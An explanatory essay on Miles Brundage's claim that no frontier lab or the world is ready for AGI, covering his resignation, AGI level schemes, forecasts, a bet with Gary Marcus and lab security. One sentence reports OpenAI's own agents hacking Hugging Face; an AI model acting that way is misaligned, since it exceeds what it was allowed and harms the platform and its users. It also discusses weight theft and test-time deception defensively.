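# Miles Brundage's assessments of readiness for AGI

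## What Miles Brundage said on leaving OpenAI

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024. In his last position, Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, he advised executives and the board on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of the work people do. On 23 October 2024 he announced his resignation in his Substack newsletter and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any of its competitors was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He has since founded a nonprofit institute that argues for independent audits of AI companies.

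AGI has no settled definition. OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, defines it by economic performance, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted this definition in *End of an Era*, an article in Obsolete on Brundage's resignation. Other definitions are based on intellect. *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, a CNBC report reprinted by NBC DFW, defines AGI as technology that equals or surpasses human intellect on a wide range of tasks. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The usual examples when Brundage resigned were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

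### His work at OpenAI

Brundage took a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, held a postdoctoral position at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy. He joined OpenAI's Policy team as a research scientist and later became Head of Policy Research. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credited the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. He also credited them with driving the first several system cards, the documents on testing and known risks that OpenAI publishes alongside a model. The teams also published research on frontier AI regulation, AI agents and compute governance, which is policy that works through control of computing hardware.

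In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over the following months. Many academic researchers thought the caution was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage was closely involved in the discussions and has defended the staged release ever since.

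As senior adviser, Brundage came to distinguish OpenAI's readiness to steward increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. The AGI Readiness team advised the company on both. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that the position had narrowed his job from safety testing methods and current governance questions to only the handling of a possible superhuman AGI.

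### The verdict and its two qualifications

Brundage wrote his post as questions and answers. One question was how OpenAI and the world were doing on AGI readiness, and he answered that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that "the world is also not ready". He did not rank OpenAI above or below its competitors.

A few lines further down, he explained that "ready for AGI" is his shorthand for "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". He thinks "AGI" is a poor term because it suggests a single line that a system either has or has not crossed, and his team had been working on a scheme of levels to replace it. Readiness in his sense has no fixed endpoint, since it has to grow as the systems become more capable. It includes governing AI as well as building it, so a lab could not achieve it alone, even with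 faultless internal practices.

Brundage did not think that OpenAI's leadership would find this verdict controversial. He called it "a different question" whether the company and the world were on track to be ready at the relevant time. He wrote that the answer depended on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how capable AI became, and how hard safety proved to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working in AI policy for the rest of his career.

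Only indirect evidence supports Brundage's remark about OpenAI's leadership. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was among the 29 people Brundage thanked for comments on drafts, so he had probably seen some version of the sentence before it was published. In a statement printed by NBC DFW, OpenAI's spokesperson fully supported Brundage's decision and praised his work, but neither accepted nor disputed the verdict.

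Brundage wrote that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about what the company needed to do, but he did not make that advice public or list the gaps in readiness. He gave more reasons for thinking the world is not ready, in various parts of his research plans. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years. Each has reason to cut corners, because none can verify how careful the others are and each suspects the others of cutting corners too. He also wrote that policymakers rarely act until they see a matter as urgent, and that no country has prepared politically or culturally for an economy in which people no longer have to work for a living. He asked Congress for more money for the agencies that deal with AI safety and chip exports. He objected to framing AI as a race between democracies and autocracies such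 as China, because he thought a zero-sum mentality raises the risk of both corner-cutting on safety and an attack on Taiwan.

Brundage's verdict on the labs is thus expert testimony. He had advised one lab's board on exactly this question, and nothing in his post lets an outsider check the verdict. His case for urgency depends less on trusting him. He wrote that there was no large gap between what the labs had internally and what the public could use, and that public information was enough to justify alarm about the pace of AI progress.

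### Why he left, and what he praised

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and said he could not easily tell which mattered most. First, staying left him no time for research he thought important, some of it on issues that cut across the whole industry. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and its output so closely scrutinised, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and thought some limits reasonable in industry, but for him they had "become too much". Second, he worked with OpenAI's people every day and could not be sure he was impartial. Outsiders also had grounds to doubt policy ideas from a company with money at stake, and they tended to dismiss an insider's warnings about rapid progress as hype. Third, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do. OpenAI had heard his advice, and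 he expected to be more effective at working on the world's readiness from outside.

Brundage called his job at OpenAI his dream job, said he was excited to see the company increase its investment in safety culture and processes, and said that people should work there in many or most cases. He argued that a lab's people and culture mattered more because regulation settled so few of the decisions about frontier AI. OpenAI offered to support his next venture with funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review his publications in return. He had not yet decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

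### What became of the team

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as he left. Its Economic Research group, which Pamela Mishkin led, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. The other members joined various teams, and some of the projects passed to Josh Achiam, who was then building a team called Mission Alignment. Brundage reported this without comment and did not say who had made the decision or why.

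Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2021 and worked closely with Brundage on governance and AGI readiness, was more open about the loss. In late 2024, she told colleagues that she was also leaving because his departure and the dissolution of the team had led her to expect that she could pursue the mission better elsewhere. She no longer saw a place at OpenAI for the kind of policy research she did. She was "unsettled" by the changes of the past year and the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She asked those who stayed to consider that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems it expected within the decade. She also wrote that she was glad the company had supported her work, including research on whether AI systems might be sentient.

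Little of the October 2024 arrangement has lasted. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) lists Achiam among recent departures from OpenAI. It also counts AGI Readiness as the second of three safety structures that OpenAI has taken apart. The first was Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people until OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. The third was Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, though an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that the company had not disbanded that team.

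### The headlines and the text

Many people will have read about the resignation in the press, which shortened Brundage's statement. NBC DFW reported his three reasons for leaving fairly, but quoted his verdict on readiness without his remark about OpenAI's leadership or his distinction between being ready and being on track. Meyer included the remark but not the distinction. NBC DFW's headline also called Brundage's group "another safety team", after Superalignment. That stretches the term, because his group advised on policy and preparedness, while Superalignment did technical research.

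Other outlets shortened Brundage's statement and also changed its meaning. The headline of Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *OpenAI’s AGI Czar Quits*, has Brundage saying that "the Company" is unready for what it is building. The line beneath adds the world, but neither mentions the other labs. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* says Brundage "expresses serious concerns about this development", meaning the closure of the team, and presents his judgment on readiness as proof. In his post, that judgment answers a general question about OpenAI and the world. He discusses the fate of the team two questions later and voices no concern about it there.

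These cuts all make Brundage look like an insider who quit and accused his employer. In the full statement, he described a lack of readiness across the whole industry, which he believed his own bosses would admit, and he did not predict that it would last.

### Courtesy or frustration

Lovely quoted the verdict in Obsolete, including both qualifications, but still suspected that Brundage's politeness hid something. His argument rests largely on timing and tone. Brundage resigned while OpenAI was planning to become a for-profit company, reportedly a condition for keeping the $6.6 billion it had just raised. In 2019, when OpenAI first created a for-profit arm, Brundage wrote that its nonprofit status was part of what had drawn him there, and that he had been worried until the details reassured him. His farewell post doesn't mention the new restructuring, however, so the link between it and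 his resignation is inferred from the timing.

Lovely also said that more than half of the safety staff had already left. Nolan reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher who supplied the estimate, had said nearly half. Fortune (2024) listed the cofounder John Schulman among those who left, along with Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever. Leike quit in open anger and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Five months later Brundage used the same phrase, "safety culture and processes", for something he was excited to see OpenAI invest more in. He may have meant it as a gentle reply to Leike or a reminder to the company, or he may have meant nothing by it.

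Lovely has a little more support in the post for his reading of the line about publishing constraints, which he took to mean that OpenAI policed Brundage's work too harshly. Meyer wrote of "increasingly restrictive" limits. Brundage's own wording is milder, and the change he described was in the company's prominence. What he did next fits his account well. His newsletter's archive has twelve entries between mid-January and mid-June 2025, on subjects from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to the EU's draft code of practice for AI companies. He clearly had things to publish, but the list doesn't show which of them OpenAI would have stopped.

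Obsolete quoted a commenter on why Brundage stopped advising OpenAI's executives, who reasoned that a man with more to say would stop only if his bosses were not listening. Meyer offered a more mundane guess, that senior hires had been taking over parts of Brundage's job and losing the economists to Chatterji was the last straw, but conceded that the post did not mention it. Brundage's farewell message to staff, which he published himself, is better evidence than either guess. He told his colleagues that they had "only so much time" to improve OpenAI's culture and processes, warned them against groupthink, and called it their obligation to speak up when it was hard, so he did see something to fix.

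Lovely explains the restraint as strategic. Public criticism from a departing safety expert puts pressure on a company, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from joining. A critic who believes that the culture can still change, and that driving these people away would therefore do harm, will leave politely. Lovely conceded that Brundage might simply have few complaints. The post doesn't show which explanation is right, because Brundage would have written much the same thing in either case.

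In March 2025 OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety that treated its caution over GPT-2 as a product of outdated assumptions about how AGI would arrive. Brundage objected publicly, Nolan reports. He praised most of the document but thought it put the burden of proof on those who raise concerns, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Someone intent on protecting OpenAI's recruitment would be unlikely to have written this, so he was probably not keeping a lasting strategic silence. The objection shows that he disagreed with the company, though over a document published after he resigned. In January 2026 he told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that one thing he had learned at OpenAI was that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts on safety: "They kind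 of write their own rules." He had made nearly the same complaint about the whole industry in his farewell post, in the passage where he urged people to work at OpenAI.

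## Ready now, and on track to be ready

Brundage wrote that nobody was ready for AGI, and that being on track to be ready was a different question. Both questions compare safeguards with capability, but on different dates. Answering either requires specifying how capable the AI is, which the term "AGI" does not do. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists definitions with little in common. One sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits, another at 10% growth in world output. METR uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

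### Levels of AI

Brundage called AGI "an overloaded phrase" and hoped to publish a paper with OpenAI on the levels his team wanted to use instead. Futurism took these levels to be the five-step scale that Bloomberg had reported in July 2024, and said he was instrumental in creating it. The match is plausible, but Brundage wrote in his post only that his team was working on the details.

OpenAI presented the scale to its employees on 9 July 2024, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reports that the company's leaders placed its systems at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a different scheme, "Levels of AGI", the year before. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, grade a system by its performance compared with people who have the relevant skill, and by its generality,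 the range of tasks it can do to that standard. A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few.

| Level | OpenAI | Google DeepMind researchers (general systems) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots: hold a conversation | Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2 | Reasoners: solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate | Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult |
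| 3 | Agents: act for a user over several days | Expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4 | Innovators: help to invent new things | Exceptional: at least as good as the top 1% |
| 5 | Organizations: do the work of an organisation | Superhuman: better than everyone |

The rows do not line up, because OpenAI's steps describe kinds of work, while the DeepMind grades describe how well a system does most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1 and wrote that level 2, "Competent AGI", came closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. They matched OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work, to level 4. So "ready for AGI" could mean ready for a system as good as the median professional or for one as good as the top 1%, and the second presumably calls for far stronger safeguards.

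Journalists were unimpressed by OpenAI's version. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI fell on the scale. Axios suspected the companies of replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to specify as AGI. The Axios article also complained that neither scheme considers AI acting on its own initiative, which is unfair to the DeepMind researchers, who do grade autonomy.

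Percentiles are easier to test than job titles, though Morris and colleagues admit that a firm classification would need a standard set of benchmark tasks. In 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, instead proposed a single score that compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models' abilities were very uneven, strong on knowledge and poor at storing long-term memories, so an average can hide the ability that matters most for safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics. Anyone assessing what a level requires therefore has to consider each dangerous ability separately.

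### Two inequalities

Let C(t) be the capability of the most advanced AI on date t, R(c) the safeguards that capability c requires, and S(t) the safeguards that a lab or state has on date t. Brundage wrote no formulas, but his distinction comes to this:

- Ready now: S(now) ≥ R(C(now))
- On track for level L: S(T) ≥ R(L), where T is the date on which level L arrives

The sign means "meet or exceed" for every kind of safeguard, so good testing does not make up for poor security. An inspector with full access could in principle find out whether a lab is ready now, but a claim to be on track depends on forecasts of when level L will arrive and what safeguards will exist by then. R(L) is also uncertain, because nobody has yet had to protect anyone from a system at that level.

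A lab may be ready now but not on track to stay ready, because its safeguards suit today's models but capability is growing faster than the safeguards are improving. It may also be behind today and catch up in time. Suppose the safeguards for some level of capability take three years to build. If models reach that level in two years, the safeguards will be a year late. If models reach it in six, the lab will have three years to spare.

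The deciding factors Brundage named fit into the second inequality. Safety and security culture, and the effect of regulation on companies' incentives, determine S(T). The progress of AI capabilities determines T, and the difficulty of safety determines R(L). He also allowed for "various other factors", and has written about one that affects T directly. Buteau's *Lessons from Miles Brundage*, a collection of dated quotations from the newsletter, includes a November 2024 passage in which Brundage asks for "brakes", meaning carefully analysed technical and policy options for slowing AI progress in case that turned out to make sense. A brake would move T later, which could put a lab on track even if its safeguards improved no faster.

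Brundage once told effective altruists that forecasting the dates of future AI was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many of the right policies hardly depended on the exact date. By October 2024 he had changed his mind, because he thought forecasts could convey urgency to policymakers. Forecasts also matter for the inequality, because without an estimate of T nobody can say whether a three-year plan is fast enough.

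In his farewell post, he did not say whether anyone was on track. He came close to answering in February 2026, in an essay that Buteau also quotes. He wrote that unless people did much more than they were doing, "we'll almost certainly stumble into a lot of bad things" that they could have avoided, and possibly into one of the worst cases. He was predicting that present efforts would fall short, while leaving open that greater efforts would succeed.

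### The forecast of December 2024

Brundage gave his own estimate of T two months after he resigned. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The same day, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years". He also listed what governments and companies should do by the end of 2025.

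Brundage's argument starts with companies betting on scaling up neural networks, which learn by slightly adjusting many numbers after each success or failure. By predicting text from the internet, the networks picked up grammar, facts, style and some ability to reason. Feedback from people, and increasingly from other AI, then made them useful at real tasks. Brundage concluded that with enough trial and error AI can outperform people at any well-defined task, and he saw o3 as a product of this approach.

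Over the next few years, he expected companies to do far more trial-and-error training, combine it with agents that operate a computer, build much bigger data centres and automate more and more of AI research. He thought this would take hard work by thousands of people but no major new paradigm. He also did not think companies would run out of ideas, chips or energy, unless there was a war over AI or a catastrophe that led a government to crack down.

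Brundage conceded that he had no "airtight argument" and expected the debate to outlast the arrival of superhuman AI. The weakest step in his argument is from well-defined tasks to nearly every cognitive domain. Trial and error works when each attempt can be scored, but much professional work has no clear score. Brundage acknowledged that some tasks were easier than others to turn into training problems, but maintained that nothing a person does on a computer was safe. He also wrote that the evidence was now all public, yet he asked readers to trust him that the chief executives' predictions were not hype, so that part of his case again rests on his testimony.

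He later became more specific. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, quotes him as expecting "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", with very big developments before then. In February 2025 Brundage took the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as further evidence that superhuman AI would be easier and cheaper to build than most people think, and that nobody would monopolise it. If he is right, many labs in several countries will need adequate safeguards at about the same time.

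One of his nearer-term forecasts appears to have failed. In 2025 he wrote that it unfortunately seemed that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, would arrive that year. Taylor judged this likely false because there was no strong sign of it. That judgment is tentative, since a capability can exist before anyone uses it to do harm.

### The bet with Gary Marcus

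Ten days after the essay, Brundage backed his confidence with a bet against Gary Marcus, a scientist and author well known for his scepticism about generative AI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two agreed on ten tasks from lists Marcus had proposed earlier, leaving out anything that required physical action. Four are tasks for an ordinary adult: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing an accurate short biography or obituary, and learning a new video game within hours. Two need professional skill: writing a persuasive legal brief without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request. The other four are at the limit of what anyone can do: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, and translating written mathematical proofs into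 a form that software can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide, with broad discretion. The judges will consider whether each task was feasible at modest cost, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but using ten entirely separate systems is not.

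At these stakes, the bet is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. But both men pledged to donate their sums whatever the result, so the outcome decides only who picks the charity, and the odds mainly serve to show publicly how sure Brundage was. He had set himself a hard test, because even if AI manages the seven other tasks, it must also produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning quality for him to win. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus users also thought it 90% likely that AI would be able to translate arbitrary proofs before 2030, so they probably doubted him because of the deadline and the prizes.

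The bet is still open. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and Taylor judged him right, crediting AI with perhaps the reading task. Progress since then is most relevant to the coding task, where programmers now report getting whole games and apps from one short prompt. But the bet requires code that is reliably free of bugs, which is a much stricter condition.

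A win for either man would prove less than it seems. Four of the ten tasks come from an older list by Marcus. Morris and colleagues commented that failure on that list might show a system was not AGI, but success would not clearly show that it was. A loss for Brundage would count against his dates but would be weak evidence about safeguards, because an AI system could do serious damage without being able to write a fine screenplay.

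### The evidence of 2026

AI progress has been about as fast as Brundage's argument required. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026, Wiblin cites an index of 40 benchmarks on which AI has improved two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. He also cites METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human professional needs. It doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months after that. The best models now often complete tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours, which is the limit of METR's tests.

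Some specific developments Brundage predicted have also begun. Anthropic says that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, a step towards automating AI research. Chips have become scarce but have not run out. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, while the world's stock of computing power was tripling every year.

Wiblin gives four reasons not to read too much into the time horizons, and they apply to Brundage's forecast as well:

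- METR's tasks are cleanly specified problems in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, where automatic checks make trial-and-error training easy.
- Coding is only a part of AI research, and as AI takes it over it fills less of the researchers' time.
- METR times people who have never seen the code before. Someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases.
- A 50% success rate is far from reliable. On METR's rule of thumb, models always complete about a third of the tasks at that length, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest.

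AI managers running a real shop and café still struggle with messy work, and Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The same gap affects Brundage's argument, because the results of 2026 strongly support what he wrote about well-defined tasks but don't settle his wider claim.

Informed people disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, and many have changed their minds. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would need another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. That reversed his view of coding agents but did not give a new date for AGI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of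 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

On 26 October 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus put the first "weakly general" AI system at September 2027 and the first general AI system at November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036). November 2030 is almost six years after Brundage's essay, which is a long time to call "the next few years". On a related question, the median of 357 forecasters put superintelligent AI about 28 months after the weakly general system. Adding the two medians gives a rough date of January 2030, ten months before the first general system is due. Different groups of people answered these questions, but the odd result that superintelligence comes before general AI also shows how much a date for AGI depends on the wording.

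Others expect a much longer wait. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, one of the people whose views Taylor collected in 2025, thought AI that can do any intellectual task a person can was at least decades away. Ilya Sutskever, whose talks Brundage recommended in his own essay, gave five to twenty years for AI that learns as well as a human. Taylor also found that most predictions about 2025 she checked overestimated progress, though bold short-term predictions come mainly from people who already expect a lot. Given this range of opinion, Brundage's forecast of rapid progress looks sound, but his "almost certain" looks too strong.

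### Whether "not ready" says anything

A sceptic could reply that Brundage's October 2024 verdict was trivially true. No one is ready for a machine that may be decades away and that people define differently, just as nobody had air traffic control before there were aeroplanes. In ordinary English, "not ready for AGI" means that today's safeguards fall short of what a future system will require, which is nearly always the case. This may be why Brundage did not expect OpenAI's leadership to disagree.

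Brundage can answer the part about distance, because his shorthand covers "increasingly capable" systems, including those that already exist. In January 2025 he wrote, in another passage that Buteau quotes, that security was "arguably already way behind" what AI's importance called for. That claim is about the present, so it can be checked without a forecast. The notes to Wiblin's episode mention that after the episode was recorded, OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident gives his claim some support, though it shows only that one lab's safeguards failed at the capability it then had.

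Levels help answer the complaint that AGI is undefined. A lab could dispute the claim "not ready for agents that work unsupervised for several days" with evidence, and someone who doubts that AGI is possible can still assess it. But a level describes only what AI can do, and the inequality also needs R(L), the safeguards for that level. OpenAI's scale, as Bloomberg reported it, included no safeguards. Morris and colleagues come closer, since they intend each of their levels to have its own benchmarks and identified risks, but identifying risks does not establish which safeguards would be enough to contain them. Without a list of sufficient safeguards, two people can agree on a system's level and still disagree about whether a lab is ready for it. Ng's estimate of decades doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it concerns when the highest levels will arrive, not the models that labs are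 running now.

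## What a frontier lab would need in order to be ready

Brundage has never published a checklist for labs, but his essays suggest one. In his farewell post he put safety and security culture first among the factors that decide whether a lab is on track. In December 2024 he called for "dramatic improvements in safety culture and processes at companies" by the end of 2025. He also made security his top priority, because nobody can govern AI without controlling where the model weights go. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. His 2025 essays add that a lab needs staff who report what goes wrong.

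### Culture, processes and people who speak up

Brundage does not define safety and security culture, but he seems to mean the habits that guide people at a lab when the law doesn't tell them what to do. He told readers thinking of joining OpenAI that everything they did and said there would shape those habits, for better or worse, before the company had extremely advanced systems to look after. He meant this for product teams as well as safety researchers. These habits also affect everyday security. Employees get annoyed when a company makes them use a work phone or log in with two-factor authentication, and a lab that drops these rules to placate them will be easier to steal from.

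Processes are routines that should work no matter who is on duty, such as testing models, patching software quickly, investigating suspicious customers and deciding who can stop a release. Brundage wants labs to follow their published safety policies and to apply these routines even to models they never release.

Employees who speak up can correct a lab from inside. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (June 2025), Brundage argued that whether they speak up can also be evidence for outsiders. If a company protects employees who report safety violations and nobody reports any, that is some reason to believe that no flagrant violation has happened. The lack of reports means very little if employees fear for their jobs.

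### Judging companies instead of models

In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, published in May 2025, Brundage proposed that AI policy focus on whether a particular company will cause a catastrophe. Most AI policy focuses on whether a particular system is safe. Policy thinking had already widened once, from the bare model to the system around it, including filters, tools and limits on access, and he wanted to widen it again.

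His main reason was security. The best argument that a system was safe had usually been that it was not capable enough to do much damage, and he expected that argument to stop holding soon. After that, safety would depend on filters and access limits, which anyone who stole the weights could remove. Testing the system doesn't show how likely a theft is, because that depends on things like whether employees can open work accounts on their own phones.

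Examining one system at a time misses other risks too. A burst of questions about flaws in open-source software may come from its maintainers or from an agency planning an attack, and only a company's investigators can find out which. A lab may keep its best model to itself and use it to build the next one, so outside testing timed to product launches misses it. The hardest case is what Brundage calls "the Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. If a company has a strong motive to deceive, inspectors have to find out whether the product it gives them is the real one, for example by asking whether managers pressed engineers to cut costs.

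Brundage added two practical arguments for assessing companies rather than AI systems. First, "system" is hard to define, since OpenAI's o3 scored differently depending on how much computing power it used, whereas a company has a legal identity and an address. Second, companies' safety policies change more slowly than their products, so outside assessors with little time would do better to check whether a company follows its policy.

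The strongest objection is to that check, because a company writes its own policy and a vague or weak one is easy to follow. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of the labs' safety plans, found the "High" security standard in OpenAI's policy so loosely worded that it would be hard to tell whether the company met it. The policies have also changed. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and the week of Brundage's essay, then five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the later edits were minor, but the argument that relies on policies changing slowly is much weaker than it was. The objection matters less for his wider proposal, because outsiders can judge a company against standards it did not write.

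### Protecting model weights

"Security doomers" is Brundage's half-joking name for people who think labs cannot keep AI safe from state hackers, or could do so only by crippling their own research. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (March 2025) he accepted most of their premises. Restricting access to a model means fewer people can work on it, and dividing up information means fewer people can notice an error. No company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, so a measure that halved a lab's speed, or drove its researchers to competitors, would be untenable. A company that pays for security also cannot be sure of benefiting, because the public may never learn of a theft.

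He proposed that labs protect less. He thought they had little hope of keeping most algorithmic ideas secret, since an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody, even inside a lab, needs direct access to the file. A data centre could therefore let questions and answers through while limiting all other traffic. For example, a cap of 10 gigabytes a day on unexplained traffic would stretch the theft of a two-terabyte file over 200 days.

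Brundage imagined a lab where model weights leave the data centre only if several people approve the transfer, cables carry only permitted kinds of data, guards watch anyone who goes near the chips, and hired attackers repeatedly test the security. Only the most sensitive models would need all of this. He pointed out that companies already protect the master keys of internet encryption, a small, valuable secret that billions of people depend on every day. Labs could share the cost by publishing secure designs, and governments could pay for some of the research.

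Critics of this plan have a strong argument that it would take too long. RAND, a US research institute, has published a scale of security levels for model weights, and level 5 is meant to protect against the most capable state attackers. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, most labs are at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. Five years from Brundage's essay is 2030, but he expects AI that is superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. AI Lab Watch thinks reaching level 5 would take a minimum of about two years, and that a lab that did it alone would fall behind competitors. Brundage's essay doesn't include a timetable that would answer these concerns. His best reply is probably that partial protection is still worth having if it makes stealing a model more expensive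 than training one.

Other objections are weaker or narrower. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues it is plausible that secure weights would make labs race harder, because a lead is worth more if nobody can steal it. *Implications of the AI security gap* warns that security strong enough to stop states would slow safety research as well. Brundage's plan deals only with theft, but the post also warns that an attacker can cause a catastrophe by sabotage alone.

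There is little public evidence of how well labs protect their weights. In autumn 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192*, an issue of his newsletter, that hired testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through weaknesses in other companies' software. The break-in suggests weaknesses in the lab's general security, but it does not show that the testers could have reached a model.

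### Why labs cut corners

Brundage thinks labs can fall short even if no one is reckless. Much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people outside the company, so a lab that considers only its own interests will spend too little on preventing it. Rivalry makes this worse because labs cannot check on one another and suspect that even sincere promises will not last. Brundage sees labs cutting corners both on everyday problems, such as biased or invented answers, and on preparing for catastrophes. He grants that commercial incentives encourage some safety, but he does not trust them to address risks that are new, ambiguous, thinly spread, or very unlikely but enormous.

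The argument is easier to check with invented numbers. Labs A and B share a market worth 12. If both take the same care, each gets 6. If only one cuts corners, it ships sooner and takes 10, leaving 2 for the other. Being careful costs a lab 2 in delay and computing. Each lab that cuts corners causes expected damage of 10, of which it bears 2, its rival bears 2 because the public blames the whole industry, and the public bears 6.

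| Invented payoffs | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 4, B 4, public 0 | A −2, B 8, public −6 |
| **A cuts corners** | A 8, B −2, public −6 | A 2, B 2, public −12 |

A gains 4 by cutting corners whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 4 if B is careful, and 2 instead of −2 if B is not. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both were careful. A promise from B doesn't change this, because A cannot see whether B is keeping it.

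Now suppose each lab can see how careful the other is, early enough to respond before anything ships. Each can then adopt the rule of being careful only as long as the other is. Cutting corners no longer earns 8, because the rival will immediately do the same. Each lab is left choosing between 4 if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners, so both stay careful.

Late discovery is much less useful. If A learns what B did only after a full generation of models, B earns 8 in that generation and 2 in each one after, instead of the 4 per generation it would earn by taking care. Cheating therefore leaves B ahead in total after one or two generations, level after three, and behind from the fourth. A lab that expects the next generation or two to settle the race would still cheat.

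Verification also does nothing for the public unless the labs themselves have something to lose. If each lab in the example instead bore only 0.5 of the damage from its own carelessness and 0.5 from its rival's, each would get 5 when both cut corners and 4 when both took care. The two labs would then prefer to be careless together, even with perfect knowledge of each other, and only outside pressure, such as a fine, would make them take care. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on LessWrong, similarly criticizes relying on openness and calls the failure "a coordination problem, not insufficient goodwill or insufficient transparency". Coordination also becomes harder as the number of labs grows, and Brundage expected dozens of companies to have dangerous systems.

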